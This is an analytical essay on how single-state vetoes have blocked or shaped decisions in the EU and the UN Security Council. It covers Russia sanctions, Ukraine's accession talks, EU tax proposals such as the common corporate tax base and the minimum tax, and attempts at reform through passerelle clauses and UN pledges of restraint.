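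The twenty-first package of sanctions on Russia was the first negotiated without Orbán. Jozwiak reports in *EU's 'Swiss Cheese' Russian Sanctions Package Exposes Persistent Divisions* that diplomats had hoped it would be easier to agree on, but governments stripped it back in disputes over Russian fish, travel visas and a cap on the price of Russian oil. Foreign ministers failed to approve it on 13 July 2026 and settled on a final version later that month. A series of veto threats had significantly weakened it by then, according to Euronews' *Chaotic sanctions negotiations expose cracks in EU front versus Russia* (2026).

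In September the list of people and organisations facing sanctions came up for renewal. Novinky's *Slovensko zablokovalo návrh na prodloužení platnosti individuálních sankcí EU proti Rusku* (2026) reports that Slovakia first blocked a proposal to renew it for twelve months instead of six. France and Slovakia then refused even a six-month renewal unless the others took Usmanov off the list, and Luxembourg supported removing another billionaire, Mikhail Fridman. On 14 September the governments gave themselves one more week.

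At least two of the three reportedly had reasons unconnected with the war. h.ua's *ЄС продовжив санкції проти Росії на 3 роки* (2026), citing Reuters, describes a possible link between Usmanov's removal and the release of French citizens held in Azerbaijan. Fridman was suing Luxembourg for $16 billion in international arbitration.

Latvia held out against the deal until the last day. It had the same veto as France, but using it would have ended the sanctions on about 3,000 people and organisations, the outcome Latvia wanted least. The Latvian politician Andris Kulbergs favoured a longer renewal but objected to lifting sanctions on Usmanov and Fridman in return, according to a statement quoted in Meduza's *Latvia blocks EU sanctions relief for Russian businessmen Usmanov and Fridman* (2026). On 22 September Latvia abstained and announced its own sanctions on the two men. Belgium also abstained,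 according to The Brussels Times' *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs* (2026).

In return for the two removals, the governments renewed the rest of the list for 36 months, until 22 September 2029. Ireland, which was chairing the Council, called the deal a "difficult compromise", according to The Insider's *EU extends Russia sanctions for three years* (2026). Slovakia had refused a twelve-month renewal at the start of the month but now accepted 36 months, which suggests that the length was never its real objection.

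Governments had already renewed the economic sanctions for a year that summer, until 31 July 2027. If they keep renewing them for a year at a time, there will be about four renewals in three years instead of the twelve that the old cycles would have required, so a government will have fewer chances to demand concessions in return for its consent. The majority agreed to two delistings and in return got a default that favours it for three years.

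Ukraine's accession talks offer more chances to block, because the EU divides them into six clusters of chapters and every government must agree to open each one. The treaties require unanimity to admit a new member, but at these intermediate steps it is only a custom. The New Union Post reported in April 2026 that no government intended to give up the custom. While Orbán was blocking the first cluster, officials partly got around him by giving Ukraine and Moldova technical guidance on all six at informal meetings.

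Magyar approved the first cluster in June 2026, after Ukraine promised to change its laws on the Hungarian minority's language, education and political rights (Xinhua's *Hungary greenlights Ukraine's EU accession negotiations after minority rights progress* (2026)). But on 1 September his government blocked preparations for the second and third clusters, the third time it had done so, because it saw no progress on that promise, according to Népszava's *Blokkolta a Magyar-kormány Ukrajna EU-csatlakozási folyamatának folytatását* (2026). Two days later Magyar also objected to any fast track for a country at war, and noted that Serbia had opened only two clusters in 15 years. As h.ua points out, minority rights belong to the first cluster, which was already open. Hungary was therefore still holding up one part of the talks to get results in another.

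After Ukraine changed its rules on minority languages, the EU opened the second and third negotiation clusters on 13 October, bringing the total to four. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that no political obstacle remained to opening the last two by the end of the year. Within about a week, Hungary had blocked them for both Ukraine and Moldova (The Ukrainian Tribune, *Hungary blocks the opening of the final two negotiation chapters*, 2026). *Ukraine's last two EU negotiation blocks stay shut* (Zoria, 2026) reported on 27 October that they were still closed.

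## EU taxation: what one state's refusal has stopped

Vetoes over Ukraine mostly delayed or weakened EU decisions, but in taxation they have kept several proposals from becoming law. EU sanctions lapse unless governments renew them, so governments must decide by a fixed date. When finance ministers fail to agree on a tax, national rules stay in force, and the talks can go on for a decade or more.

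### The common corporate tax base

A company that operates in several EU countries has to calculate its taxable profit separately under each country's rules. It can also cut its tax bill by shifting profits to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, for example by letting that subsidiary own its patents and charge the rest of the group for using them. In 2011 the European Commission proposed a Common Consolidated Corporate Tax Base to deal with both problems. A group would add up its EU profits under one set of rules. A formula based on its staff, assets and sales in each country would then divide the total among the member states, and each state would tax its share at its own rate.

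Parliaments in Ireland, Britain, the Netherlands, Sweden, Malta and several other countries formally objected, mostly because they considered company tax a national matter. Ireland also stood to lose revenue. Multinationals report large profits there but have most of their customers elsewhere, so the formula would have moved much of that profit to bigger countries.

The Commission tried again in 2016 with a two-step version, first the common rules and then the sharing of profits. Many of the same parliaments objected, and ministers never agreed on even the first step. In 2023 the Commission replaced the plan with BEFIT (Business in Europe: Framework for Income Taxation). For a transitional period, BEFIT would divide a group's profits according to where it had reported them in recent years, which would leave the low-tax countries with most of the profits they have now.

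That concession has not produced a deal. The European Parliament, which only gives an opinion on tax, was also divided in July 2025, when a committee faced 361 amendments, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs fail to agree on ‘BEFIT’ initiative*. Negotiations were continuing in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026).

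### The financial transaction tax

After the financial crisis of 2008, many governments wanted banks to pay more tax. In September 2011 the Commission proposed taxing trades in shares and bonds at 0.1% and derivatives at 0.01%. Britain feared that trading would leave London for New York or Asia unless those places had the same tax. Sweden had taxed share trading in the 1980s and abolished the tax in 1991, after much of the trading had moved to London.

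By mid-2012 ministers had accepted that the 27 would not agree on a financial transaction tax. Eleven states, including Germany, France, Italy and Spain, then got permission to go ahead without the rest through enhanced cooperation. The European Parliament's *Financial transaction tax (FTT)* explains that enhanced cooperation does not change the voting rule, so the eleven still had to agree unanimously. Estonia left, and the other ten argued about which trades to tax and whether to exempt pension funds. In 2019 Germany proposed taxing only purchases of shares in large companies, which would have raised about €3.5 billion a year. Austria rejected this because it spared the speculative trading that the tax was meant to discourage.

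In 2023 the Commission called the prospects of agreement on a financial transaction tax "limited". Its October 2025 work programme lists the tax among four tax proposals to withdraw, according to Accountancy Europe's *Tax policy updates* (2025). Matthias Ecke, the German MEP who was drafting the European Parliament's report on taxing finance, criticised that decision in February 2026 (Agence Europe's *Matthias Ecke MEP believes that financial transaction taxes should be harmonised*). Meanwhile, France, Italy and Spain have introduced their own transaction taxes.

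### The digital services tax

In March 2018 the Commission proposed a 3% tax on large digital companies' revenue from online advertising, marketplaces and the sale of users' data. The tax was meant as a stopgap until governments agreed on how to tax companies that earn money in countries where they have no offices. The Commission argued that digital businesses paid an effective rate of 9.5%, compared with 23.2% for traditional ones, based on a model of hypothetical investments rather than companies' actual tax payments.

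Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland opposed the tax. Ireland hosts the European headquarters of several American technology companies. The Nordic governments objected to taxing revenue, which a company has even when it makes a loss. They also worried that taxing foreign companies for having customers in a country would set a precedent that large markets could use to tax Nordic exporters. All four preferred to wait for a worldwide agreement, and some feared American retaliation. France and Germany narrowed the proposal to advertising, but the four still refused in March 2019.

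The veto kept the tax out of the objectors' own countries but did not stop other states from adopting national taxes. France adopted a 3% tax that July, and Italy, Spain and Austria followed. The United States threatened them with tariffs. The EU-wide tax was still on the Commission's agenda after the withdrawals announced in October 2025, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff.

### Energy taxation

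The EU's minimum tax rates on fuel and electricity date from 2003. They are mostly set by volume, so some of the dirtiest fuels are taxed the least. In 2011 the Commission proposed taking carbon emissions into account, but it withdrew the proposal after governments changed it so much that it no longer served its purpose. In July 2021 the Commission proposed basing the rates on energy content and environmental harm rather than volume. Fossil fuels used for flights and shipping within the EU would also lose their full exemption, according to the European Parliament's *Revision of the Energy Taxation Directive (ETD)*.

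In November 2025, EU governments came closest to agreeing on a revised energy taxation directive. Many could accept a compromise, but two opposed it, a source told Agence Europe (*Revision of European directive on energy taxation* (2025)). The main disputes were about aviation and shipping fuels and the rate for natural gas (Bloomberg Tax's *Officials Make Little Progress on EU Energy Tax Overhaul* (2025)). The proposed agreement then dropped off the finance ministers' agenda (Europe.Table's *Energy taxes* (2025)).

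Some of the discontent came from those who wanted a stronger text. *ETD*, by the French environmental group Bloom Association, names thirteen countries that had reservations. Some were disappointed by the lack of environmental ambition and others were worried about competitiveness. Bloom hoped that a government would veto the compromise because the text would protect fossil fuel subsidies until 2035. But a veto would have kept the 2003 rules, so hoping for one made sense only if a better offer was likely to follow. No better offer had come by February 2026, when the Commission was still urging governments to finish.

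In July 2026 the Commission proposed a narrower measure that would bar states from taxing electricity more heavily than gas. Many governments dispute its legal basis, according to EconoTimes' *EU States Dispute Tax Basis, Seek More Say Over Grid Tariffs* (2026). EU energy laws normally pass by qualified majority, but they need unanimity if they are mainly about tax. In October more than a dozen countries complained that the plan would undermine national control of energy taxation (Euronews, *EU energy ministers push back against new gas tax plans*, 2026).

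A levy on oil and gas companies' excess profits raises the same legal question. Governments adopted a temporary levy by majority vote in 2022 as an emergency measure. Euronews' *EU windfall tax on fossil fuel profits legally feasible, study finds* (2026) describes a legal study suggesting that a new levy could avoid the unanimity requirement if its purpose were climate or energy policy rather than revenue.

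### Why having no common rule suits low-tax states

Without a common EU rule on company tax, member states keep competing to attract companies and their profits. This default is better for some states than for others. Suppose a small country taxes €10 billion of domestic profits at 25% and collects €2.5 billion. If it halves its rate and attracts €20 billion of profits from abroad, it collects €3.75 billion. A large country with €200 billion of domestic profits would lose €25 billion by halving the same rate, and would have to attract another €200 billion of profits to recover the loss.

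Small states therefore gain the most from low tax rates, and under unanimity any one of them can preserve tax competition by voting no. Governments that want a common rule have to offer that state something better than the revenue it already collects.

The other states bear some of the cost. In *Towards a more efficient and democratic decision making in EU tax policy* (2019), the European Commission argues that when one state cuts its tax on income that can easily move, such as returns on capital, others cut theirs to keep that income from leaving. It says they then raise taxes on what cannot move so easily, mainly wages and consumption, so workers and local businesses pay more. The Commission does not object to all tax competition, but argues that this kind reduces every government's choices.

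The average top rate of company tax in the EU fell from about 32% in 2000 to about 22% in 2018. Revenue from the tax held up much better as a share of the economy, partly because governments closed exemptions and profits grew. Tax competition has clearly pushed rates down, but its overall cost to governments is harder to show.

The interests of low-tax states also do not explain every veto. Denmark, Sweden and Finland are not tax havens, but they opposed the digital tax because they expected to lose from a new way of dividing revenue among countries. Like Ireland, they were in a comfortable position because they were content with the existing rules.

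### The minimum tax that passed

In December 2022 the EU adopted a directive requiring large companies to pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country, even though Hungary's rate was 9% and Ireland's 12.5%. Unlike the other proposals, this one had the advantage of coming from a worldwide agreement that changed what a low-tax state could gain by refusing.

More than 130 countries reached that agreement in October 2021, in talks run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Its "Pillar One" would give countries more power to tax the largest multinationals on sales to their residents, and its "Pillar Two" was the minimum tax. Estonia, Hungary and Ireland joined only in the last days, after winning some changes. Ireland, for instance, had "at least 15%" changed to "15%", to reassure companies that the rate would not rise.

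The 15% minimum tax applies to groups with yearly revenue of €750 million or more. Suppose a German group has a Hungarian subsidiary that earns €100 million and pays 9% tax on it. Leaving aside an allowance for staff and buildings, Germany can collect the remaining 6%, or €6 million, from the parent company. If Germany does not, other countries where the group operates can. Hungary can also charge the extra tax itself before other countries do. The company pays 15% in every case, so a country that keeps a lower rate for such companies mostly gives revenue to other governments.

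The Commission proposed a directive to put this into EU law in December 2021. Estonia, Malta, Poland and Sweden had reservations. Ministers won over three of them by postponing the start to the end of 2023 and letting states with few large companies delay it for six more years. In April 2022 only Poland still refused. It wanted a legal guarantee that the minimum tax would not take effect without Pillar One, because it feared the biggest digital companies would otherwise escape.

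Many officials suspected that Poland really wanted the €35 billion in EU recovery money that the Commission was withholding in a dispute over the independence of Polish judges. Poland denied a connection. The Commission approved Poland's recovery plan on 1 June, the finance ministers approved it on 17 June, and Poland accepted the tax the same day. The timing supports the suspicion, but Poland's argument had some merit, because governments later missed their June 2024 deadline for signing a treaty on Pillar One and the minimum tax went ahead without it.

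Hungary, which had raised no objection in April, then announced its own veto at the June meeting. It argued that the war in Ukraine and high inflation had changed the situation, and that a higher tax would lead to job losses in Europe. The United States responded by ending its tax treaty with Hungary. In September, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands promised to introduce the minimum tax through national law if the EU could not agree.

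Hungary dropped its objection in December as part of the wider deal over Ukraine's loan and Hungary's own EU funds. It also won the right to count a local business tax towards the 15% minimum, which let it keep its 9% rate and collect much of any remaining difference itself. Poland delayed the whole package again for about a day before approving it.

EU money clearly helped to buy Hungary's consent, though we can't know whether Hungary would have agreed without it. But the worldwide agreement had also made the veto less useful, because even if Hungary had blocked the directive, its largest foreign investors would still have faced the tax in their home countries. A veto over the common corporate tax base, by contrast, fully protected the profits that a low-tax state had attracted.

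The worldwide agreement has since lost much of its reach. The United States never adopted the minimum tax, and President Trump declared in January 2025 that the deal had no force there. Congress considered a punitive tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. In June 2025 the other G7 governments agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the parts of the system that let one country tax profits earned in another, and Congress dropped the proposal. The wider OECD group adopted the exemption in January 2026. The exemption is based on the United States having its own minimum tax on foreign profits, with different rules. A country can still charge the 15% minimum on profits that American companies earn within its borders.

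The EU directive remains in force, and unanimity now protects it because repeal would need the consent of all 27 governments. A single government can therefore stop others that regret agreeing to the tax from repealing it, just as a single government has been able to block a common tax base since 2011.

### The case for keeping the veto

Elections are often fought over taxes, and finance ministers have to defend them to the people who pay. If other countries could impose a tax by majority, voters could not remove the governments responsible. Losing the veto would matter most to small states. Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta and Cyprus together have less than 2% of the EU's population, so under qualified majority they could not come close to blocking a proposal on their own. Daily News Hungary's *Von der Leyen* (2026) names Malta and Cyprus as countries that regard unanimity as essential protection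 against larger members. Small states on the edge of Europe may also argue that low taxes make up for a small home market and high transport costs, which large countries do not face.

Another argument holds that tax competition is good for citizens. James Buchanan, who co-wrote *The Calculus of Consent*, and Geoffrey Brennan argued in *The Power to Tax* (1980) that governments tend to tax more than their citizens want. Governments have to show more restraint if people and companies can leave for a lower-tax country. On this view, a common tax agreed among governments resembles price-fixing among companies. But this restraint protects employees much less than companies that can move their profits, and employees may end up paying the difference.

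Malta made the small-state argument in a dispute over tobacco tax. In July 2025, the Commission proposed raising the minimum tax on cigarettes and extending minimum rates to vapes and nicotine pouches. On 9 November 2026, 26 governments supported a compromise and only Malta refused (Novinky's *Ministři financí EU nenašli shodu na zdanění tabáku, proti byla Malta*, 2026). Malta's finance minister, Clyde Caruana, shares the health aims but considers the rates too high for a small economy, particularly those on pouches. He also opposes automatic increases that would reduce national control (Illum's *Malta tgħid le għar-riforma tat-taxxa Ewropea fuq it-tabakk*).

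Clearing the Air's *EU nicotine tax talks fail*, an opinion piece on a nicotine policy site, describes the concessions negotiators had already made. Sweden accepted a low minimum rate for pouches, but Finland, tired of cheap Swedish tobacco crossing its border, found it too low. Ministers then removed the pouch rate. Estonia and Malta objected to linking the rates to inflation and purchasing power, so the Irish presidency removed that link too. Estonia then agreed, but Malta did not. Cyprus would get until 2036 to comply with the higher cigarette taxes, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus gets more time on cigarette taxes on the table* (2026).

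The compromise dropped the two features that Caruana criticised most, so Malta's remaining objection seems to be to the other rates or to common rates in principle. Observers expected it to yield when ministers returned to the subject in December. Malta can reasonably say that it knows its own economy best, but low cigarette taxes in one country also harm its neighbours, as Finland's complaint about pouches shows. Those neighbours cannot stop the harm if that country vetoes common rates.

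### The Commission's case of 2019

In January 2019 the Commission proposed moving gradually to qualified majority voting on tax. It cited the cost of tax competition and four problems with unanimity. Governments do not negotiate seriously when they know they can veto the result. The laws that do pass tend to be weak, because they have to suit the most reluctant member. A government can also hold up a tax law to get something unrelated. In 2016 some governments delayed a directive against tax avoidance to get permission to change their VAT systems. Finally, a law adopted unanimously can be changed only unanimously, so governments hesitate to agree to anything they might regret.

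The Commission's best example of delay is a directive on taxing savings that people hold in other EU countries. It took more than fourteen years to adopt, and an amendment to close its loopholes took another six. The Commission also conceded that governments had agreed on several laws against tax avoidance and fraud since 2015. It attributed these agreements largely to public anger over leaks such as the Panama Papers, and argued that progress on tax policy should not depend on scandals.

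It put figures on some of what unanimity had delayed or stopped.

| Proposal | Commission's estimate | What the figure assumes |
|---|---|---|
| New VAT system | Would help close a gap of €147 billion a year | This is the whole gap in VAT collection, not the part the reform would recover |
| Common corporate tax base | Up to 1.2% more growth, or about €180 billion | A long-run upper limit, applied to the EU economy of 2017 |
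| Financial transaction tax | €57 billion a year in revenue | All member states adopt the 2011 proposal |
| Digital services tax | About €5 billion a year in revenue | All member states adopt the 2018 proposal |
| Standard VAT return | €15 billion a year less paperwork for companies | Governments keep the simple form first proposed |

These figures cannot be added up to give the cost of the veto. A new tax moves money from taxpayers to governments, so its revenue is not a gain to Europe as a whole, whereas extra growth or less paperwork would be. The estimates also hold only if a majority would have adopted each proposal roughly as the Commission wrote it. That is plausible for the digital tax, which only four small countries openly opposed at the end. It is doubtful for the financial transaction tax, because only eleven countries asked to take part and a qualified majority needs 55% of member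 states. When those eleven began, the Commission expected their version to raise €30 to €35 billion, but by 2019 the ten that remained were discussing a tax that would raise about a tenth of that.

The Commission assured governments that majority voting would not give the EU any new powers over tax, and called fears that the EU would interfere with company tax rates "unjustified". A commentary on the Kluwer Tax Blog supports the change but points out that each state would still lose influence over how the EU uses its existing powers. The minimum tax directive supports this point. Less than four years after the Commission's assurance, the directive set a minimum tax rate of 15% for large companies, and with majority voting the EU could have adopted it without Hungary's consent.

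The plan had four steps. The first covered cooperation against fraud, the second taxes that serve other aims such as protecting the climate, the third VAT and excise duties, and the fourth the corporate tax base and digital taxation. The Commission asked EU leaders to decide quickly on the first two and to consider the others by the end of 2025, but by then the leaders had taken none of the four steps.

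## Attempts to limit the two vetoes

Any one EU government can block the Commission's 2019 proposal to move to majority voting on tax. Reformers at the UN face the same obstacle, because those who hold a veto must agree to give it up. Under Article 108 of the Charter, two-thirds of the General Assembly must vote for an amendment, and two-thirds of UN members, now 129 states, must ratify it before it takes effect, including all five permanent members. Any one of the five can therefore keep its veto by refusing to ratify.

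Permanent members have sometimes ratified amendments they disliked. In December 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen. France and the Soviet Union voted against, Britain and the United States abstained, and only Nationalist China voted in favour. The many newly independent states in the Assembly wanted the change, and by August 1965 all five permanent members had ratified it. The five gave up little, because they kept their vetoes. The Assembly has never adopted an amendment that limits the veto, and Security Council Report considers one unlikely in the near to medium term.

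### The EU's passerelle clauses

Passerelle clauses let EU governments move a subject from unanimity to qualified majority voting without amending the treaties, if all of them agree. The clause for foreign policy, in Article 31 of the Treaty on European Union, requires a unanimous decision by the European Council. A broader clause in Article 48(7) also covers tax. Besides unanimity, it requires the European Parliament's consent, and any national parliament can block the change by objecting within six months. Neither clause covers military or defence decisions.

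Abstentions do not block a unanimous decision in the European Council, so a leader who mildly disliked such a change could abstain and let it through, but a single vote against would stop it.

Governments used a similar clause in December 2004, under an earlier treaty, to move decisions on border controls and illegal immigration to majority voting, but they kept unanimity for legal migration. They have not yet used either of the two clauses above, which have been in force since 2009, although the Commission asked them in September 2018 to use the foreign-policy clause for sanctions, statements on human rights and civilian missions.

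### Pledges of restraint at the UN

Unable to amend the UN Charter, most reformers at the UN have tried to persuade the permanent members to use the veto less. In 2001 a commission set up by Canada proposed that the five should not veto military intervention to protect civilians if a majority supported it and their "vital state interests" were not involved. At a summit in 2005, world leaders endorsed a responsibility to protect people from atrocities, but their declaration did not mention veto restraint. Security Council Report attributes the omission to pressure from China, Russia and the United States.

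Five small states (Costa Rica, Jordan, Liechtenstein, Singapore and Switzerland) tried again in 2012 with a draft Assembly resolution that asked permanent members to explain their vetoes and not to veto action on atrocities. The permanent members opposed it strongly, and some other states feared it would distract from enlarging the Council. The sponsors withdrew the resolution after the UN's chief lawyer advised that it would need a two-thirds majority.

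Two voluntary pledges followed in 2015, the fifth year of the war in Syria. France and Mexico proposed that the five permanent members collectively agree not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity. So far 107 states support the idea, but France is the only permanent member among them. France has suggested that the Secretary-General could identify the cases where the pledge would apply, on his own initiative or at the request of the UN's human rights chief or of about fifty states.

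The other pledge, a Code of Conduct drawn up by a group of small and medium-sized states, applies to both elected and permanent members of the Council. A state that joins promises not to vote against a "credible" draft resolution for timely and decisive action to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. Britain made the word "credible" a condition of joining, and each government judges for itself whether a draft is credible. Supporters may still abstain, and enough abstentions can also defeat a draft. The Code is supported by 130 UN members, including Britain and France but not China, Russia or the United States.

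Neither pledge appears to have prevented a veto. Britain and France joined, but they had already stopped using the veto, last casting one in 1989. China, Russia and the United States, which still used it, did not join. Russia later vetoed fourteen more drafts on Syria, many of them about the kind of atrocity the pledges covered.

An American promise had no more effect. In September 2022 President Biden told the General Assembly that permanent members, including the United States, should refrain from using the veto except in "rare, extraordinary situations". The United States had not used its veto in the two years before the speech, but after the war in Gaza began, it cast six in thirteen months. It could argue that the war was an extraordinary situation, and a promise with such an exception restrains a government only when little is at stake.

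Some lawyers argue that permanent members already have a duty not to veto action against atrocities. Jennifer Trahan, a legal scholar, contends that such a veto can violate the Genocide Convention, the Geneva Conventions and the Charter's purposes. She suggests that the General Assembly ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion, a request that no permanent member could veto. Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, called for such an opinion in September 2025. Other lawyers doubt that the duty exists and point out that governments worded the 2005 declaration carefully to avoid creating one. The Court's opinion would not bind the permanent members, though it might make such vetoes harder to defend.

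### A debate after every veto

On 26 April 2022 the General Assembly adopted a resolution, led by Liechtenstein, that requires the Assembly to meet for a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless it is already discussing the same situation in an emergency special session. The resolution invites the Security Council to send a report on the veto at least 72 hours before the debate, and puts the state that cast the veto at the top of the speakers' list. Vetoing states do not have to speak, but by the end of 2025 all of them had.

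The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, ten years after the five small states had failed. It changes only the Assembly's own schedule, so the permanent members did not have to give anything up. It also helped that Russia had vetoed a draft resolution on its invasion of Ukraine two months earlier. Britain, France and the United States were among the 83 sponsors. Security Council Report suggests that Britain and France gave up little by sponsoring it because they no longer used the veto, and that the United States was used to hearing its vetoes on Israel criticised in the Assembly.

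The next table counts the drafts and amendments that vetoes stopped each year. China joined some of the Russian vetoes and cast none alone.

| Year | Proposals stopped | By Russia | By the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2019 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2020 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2021 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2022 | 4 (3 after the resolution) | 4 | 0 |
| 2023 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
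| 2026, to the end of October | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Vetoes stopped 23 proposals in the four and a half years after the resolution, compared with 14 in the four and a half years before it. The total for 2024 was the highest since 1986. The war in Gaza accounts for much of the rise, so the increase does not show that the debates encouraged vetoes. There is also no evidence in the record that the debates prevented any, although they may have. Security Council Report broadly favours the resolution but concludes that it has not curtailed the veto.

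The debates have made vetoes easier to study. The Assembly had held thirteen by the end of 2025, and governments sometimes use them to describe private negotiations. Kuwait's account of the six versions of the Strait of Hormuz draft, for example, came from one of these debates. Russia has used them to defend the veto. In July 2022 its delegate said that vetoes rarely reflect disagreements of principle and often come from tactical struggles in which members try to make an opponent look bad. Sponsors do sometimes force a vote they expect to lose, but that doesn't explain why Russia also vetoed drafts that their sponsors badly wanted to pass, such as those on aid to Syria.

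The debates don't have to end in a decision. In a 2024 publication for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Oona Hathaway and Stewart Patrick raised the idea of a body, such as a standing working group, that would make an Assembly resolution more likely after each veto. The permanent members still resist even mild written criticism of the veto. In September 2025 the Assembly called on states to refrain from "measures impeding action" against atrocities. Many governments had wanted the text to name the veto, but some permanent members refused.

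### The EU campaign of 2026

Viktor Orbán lost Hungary's election on 12 April 2026. The next day, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for majority voting in foreign policy. In May, Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič told the European Parliament that governments did not need to wait for new treaties because they already had the passerelle clauses, according to Agence Europe's *Maroš Šefčovič advocates acting without changing European treaties*.

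Germany campaigned for the same change. On 6 May its foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, presented a six-point plan that included majority voting on foreign policy, a smaller Commission and admitting new members in phases. He argued that the EU decided too slowly for a worsening security situation (Yenişafak, *Germany unveils 6-point plan to overhaul EU decision-making*, 2026). In June EU leaders scheduled a "strategic discussion" of enlargement and internal reform for 15 October. Officials told The New Union Post (2026) there was "some appetite" for discussing French and German ideas.

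On 1 September eleven governments wrote to the EU's foreign-policy chief, Kaja Kallas. Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania, Spain and Sweden signed the letter. They wanted to keep seeking consensus, but warned that if consensus prevented action, "we will have legitimacy but no strength". Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes* lists their three proposals:

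- Governments should make more use of constructive abstention.
- They should stop linking foreign-policy decisions to unrelated disputes.
- The EU should examine which decisions it could move to majority voting under the existing treaties.

Only the last of these would change a voting rule. The other two ask governments to behave better under the present one, and the signatories appealed to the EU principle of "loyal cooperation" (Tuhina, in *Francuska i Nemačka među 11 članica EU koje traže ukidanje prava veta*). Within two weeks, two of the signatories, France and Luxembourg, were doing what the letter complained of by seeking to remove two billionaires from the Russia sanctions list, reportedly for reasons unconnected with the war.

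The coalition has not grown much. In May 2023 nine governments formed a group of friends of majority voting in foreign policy. Seven of them signed the 2026 letter, along with Austria, Denmark, Romania and Sweden. The other two, Italy and Slovenia, did not sign. The eleven signatories have more than 60% of the EU's population, which would not be enough even for a qualified majority, and using the passerelle clause requires all 27 member states to agree.

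Planned enlargement gives supporters of majority voting a way to press other governments for reform. France, Germany and the Netherlands worry that new members could block common policies, according to the Balkan Civil Society Development Network's *European Council to discuss enlargement policy reforms on 15 October*. Because admitting a country also requires unanimity, a government that wants majority voting could refuse to admit Ukraine or Montenegro until the others accept reform. This might persuade governments that care more about enlargement than about their own vetoes, but it would not persuade one that is happy to see both enlargement and reform blocked.

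### What came of the letter

On 6 October the Commission published its own plan, *Preparing for a Larger Union*. Albanian Daily News' *EU Roadmap for a Larger Union* (2026) reports that the plan proposes using passerelle clauses for sanctions, other foreign and security policy, human rights and measures against tax fraud. Ministers would also decide some steps in accession talks by majority, including the opening of each cluster, but admitting a new member would still require unanimity. The plan is not legally binding, as The New Union Post's *What is (and is not) in the pre-enlargement policy reviews* (2026) notes.

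The Commission suggests two safeguards to reassure governments that might be outvoted. One is an "emergency brake" for essential national interests. The other, the Ioannina mechanism, obliges ministers to keep talking for a reasonable time when a measure's opponents are fairly close to being able to block it. It delays a decision without preventing it. The effect of an emergency brake would depend on its design. The existing one in foreign policy preserves the veto because the leaders still decide by unanimity, but a government must state its reasons, which makes it harder to hold up a decision over something unrelated.

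EU leaders discussed and adopted conclusions on reform on 15 October (European Council, 2026). They argued that the EU needs to prepare for new members, according to Europa Press's *Los líderes europeos defienden reformar la UE para prepararla a su ampliación* (2026), and told officials to work on the enlargement proposals, according to DTT-NET's *EU leaders task officials with shaping enlargement 'proposals'* (2026). They did not move any subject to majority voting. The New Union Post's *European Council left EU enlargement without a real strategy* (2026) found no sign in the conclusions of a new approach to internal reform.

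Later that month, Hungary blocked the last two clusters of accession talks for Ukraine and Moldova. Under the Commission's plan, ministers could have outvoted Hungary. Péter Magyar's government has kept using the veto, although Orbán's defeat was expected to make it easier to remove.

### The case for keeping the EU veto

In a joint paper in May 2022, thirteen governments, many of them from smaller states, opposed "unconsidered and premature" moves towards changing the EU treaties. The signatories were Bulgaria, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Poland, Romania, Slovenia and Sweden. They argued that the EU's response to the pandemic and to Russia's invasion of Ukraine showed how much it could do under its existing rules. Four of the thirteen later signed the letter of 2026, but this does not necessarily mean they had changed their minds, because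 the passerelle clauses are part of the existing rules.

The EU eventually adopted every package of sanctions over Ukraine, which partly supports the thirteen. But they wrote their paper three months into the war, before most of Hungary's blocks.

Others defend the veto as a matter of sovereignty. The European Conservative's *EU Commission Pushes for Massive Power Grab Ahead of EU Enlargement* accuses the Commission of overreach, and *Europe's Foreign Policy Veto Is Not a Flaw* (Welborn, 2026) presents the foreign-policy veto as still vital. The veto also protects small states on the issues that matter most to them. Most EU governments have only a passing interest in drilling off Cyprus, but Cyprus sees it as a question of its own territory. Majority voting counts weak and strong preferences equally, so without a veto Cyprus could be outvoted on the subject it cares about most by states that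 barely care about it. However, Cyprus used its veto in 2020 on sanctions against Belarus, even though it had no objection to them.

To address the small states' concern, the European Parliament has proposed rebalancing qualified majority voting between larger and smaller states, with higher thresholds for the most sensitive decisions. This would require new treaties, which every government would have to agree to. In October 2025, Parliament itself voted by only 310 to 277 to approve a report in favour of treaty reform and wider majority voting, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament approves report calling for review of Treaties*.

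Small states have led the campaign against the veto at the UN, but some are among the firmest defenders of the veto in the EU. In both cases they are protecting themselves against larger states, since Liechtenstein has no veto in the Security Council and Malta has one in the EU.

### Which routes have changed behaviour

Reformers have tried to change the voting rules, make using a veto more damaging to a state's reputation, or limit which decisions can be vetoed.

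| Route | What it changes | Who must agree | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter amendment | The rule | 129 states, including all five permanent members | None on the veto |
| Current passerelle clauses | The rule, for chosen subjects | All 27 governments | Not used |
| French–Mexican pledge and Code of Conduct | Reputational cost | Each state, for itself | No veto clearly prevented |
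| Assembly debate after each veto | Reputational cost | The General Assembly | Vetoing states explain themselves but veto no less |
| A treaty article that allows majority voting | Scope | A qualified majority of EU governments | Russian assets stayed frozen |

The last route has had the largest effect, because veto holders cannot stop it. The EU used Article 122 to keep Russia's central-bank assets frozen even though Hungary and Slovakia voted against it. Reviving the UN Charter's duty to abstain would also narrow the veto's scope, but the permanent members can resist that in practice. States have had more success taking a question to a body where no one has a veto, as when they let the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons identify those behind attacks in Syria. This works only if the other body has the necessary powers, and no UN body except the Security Council can order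 sanctions or the use of force.

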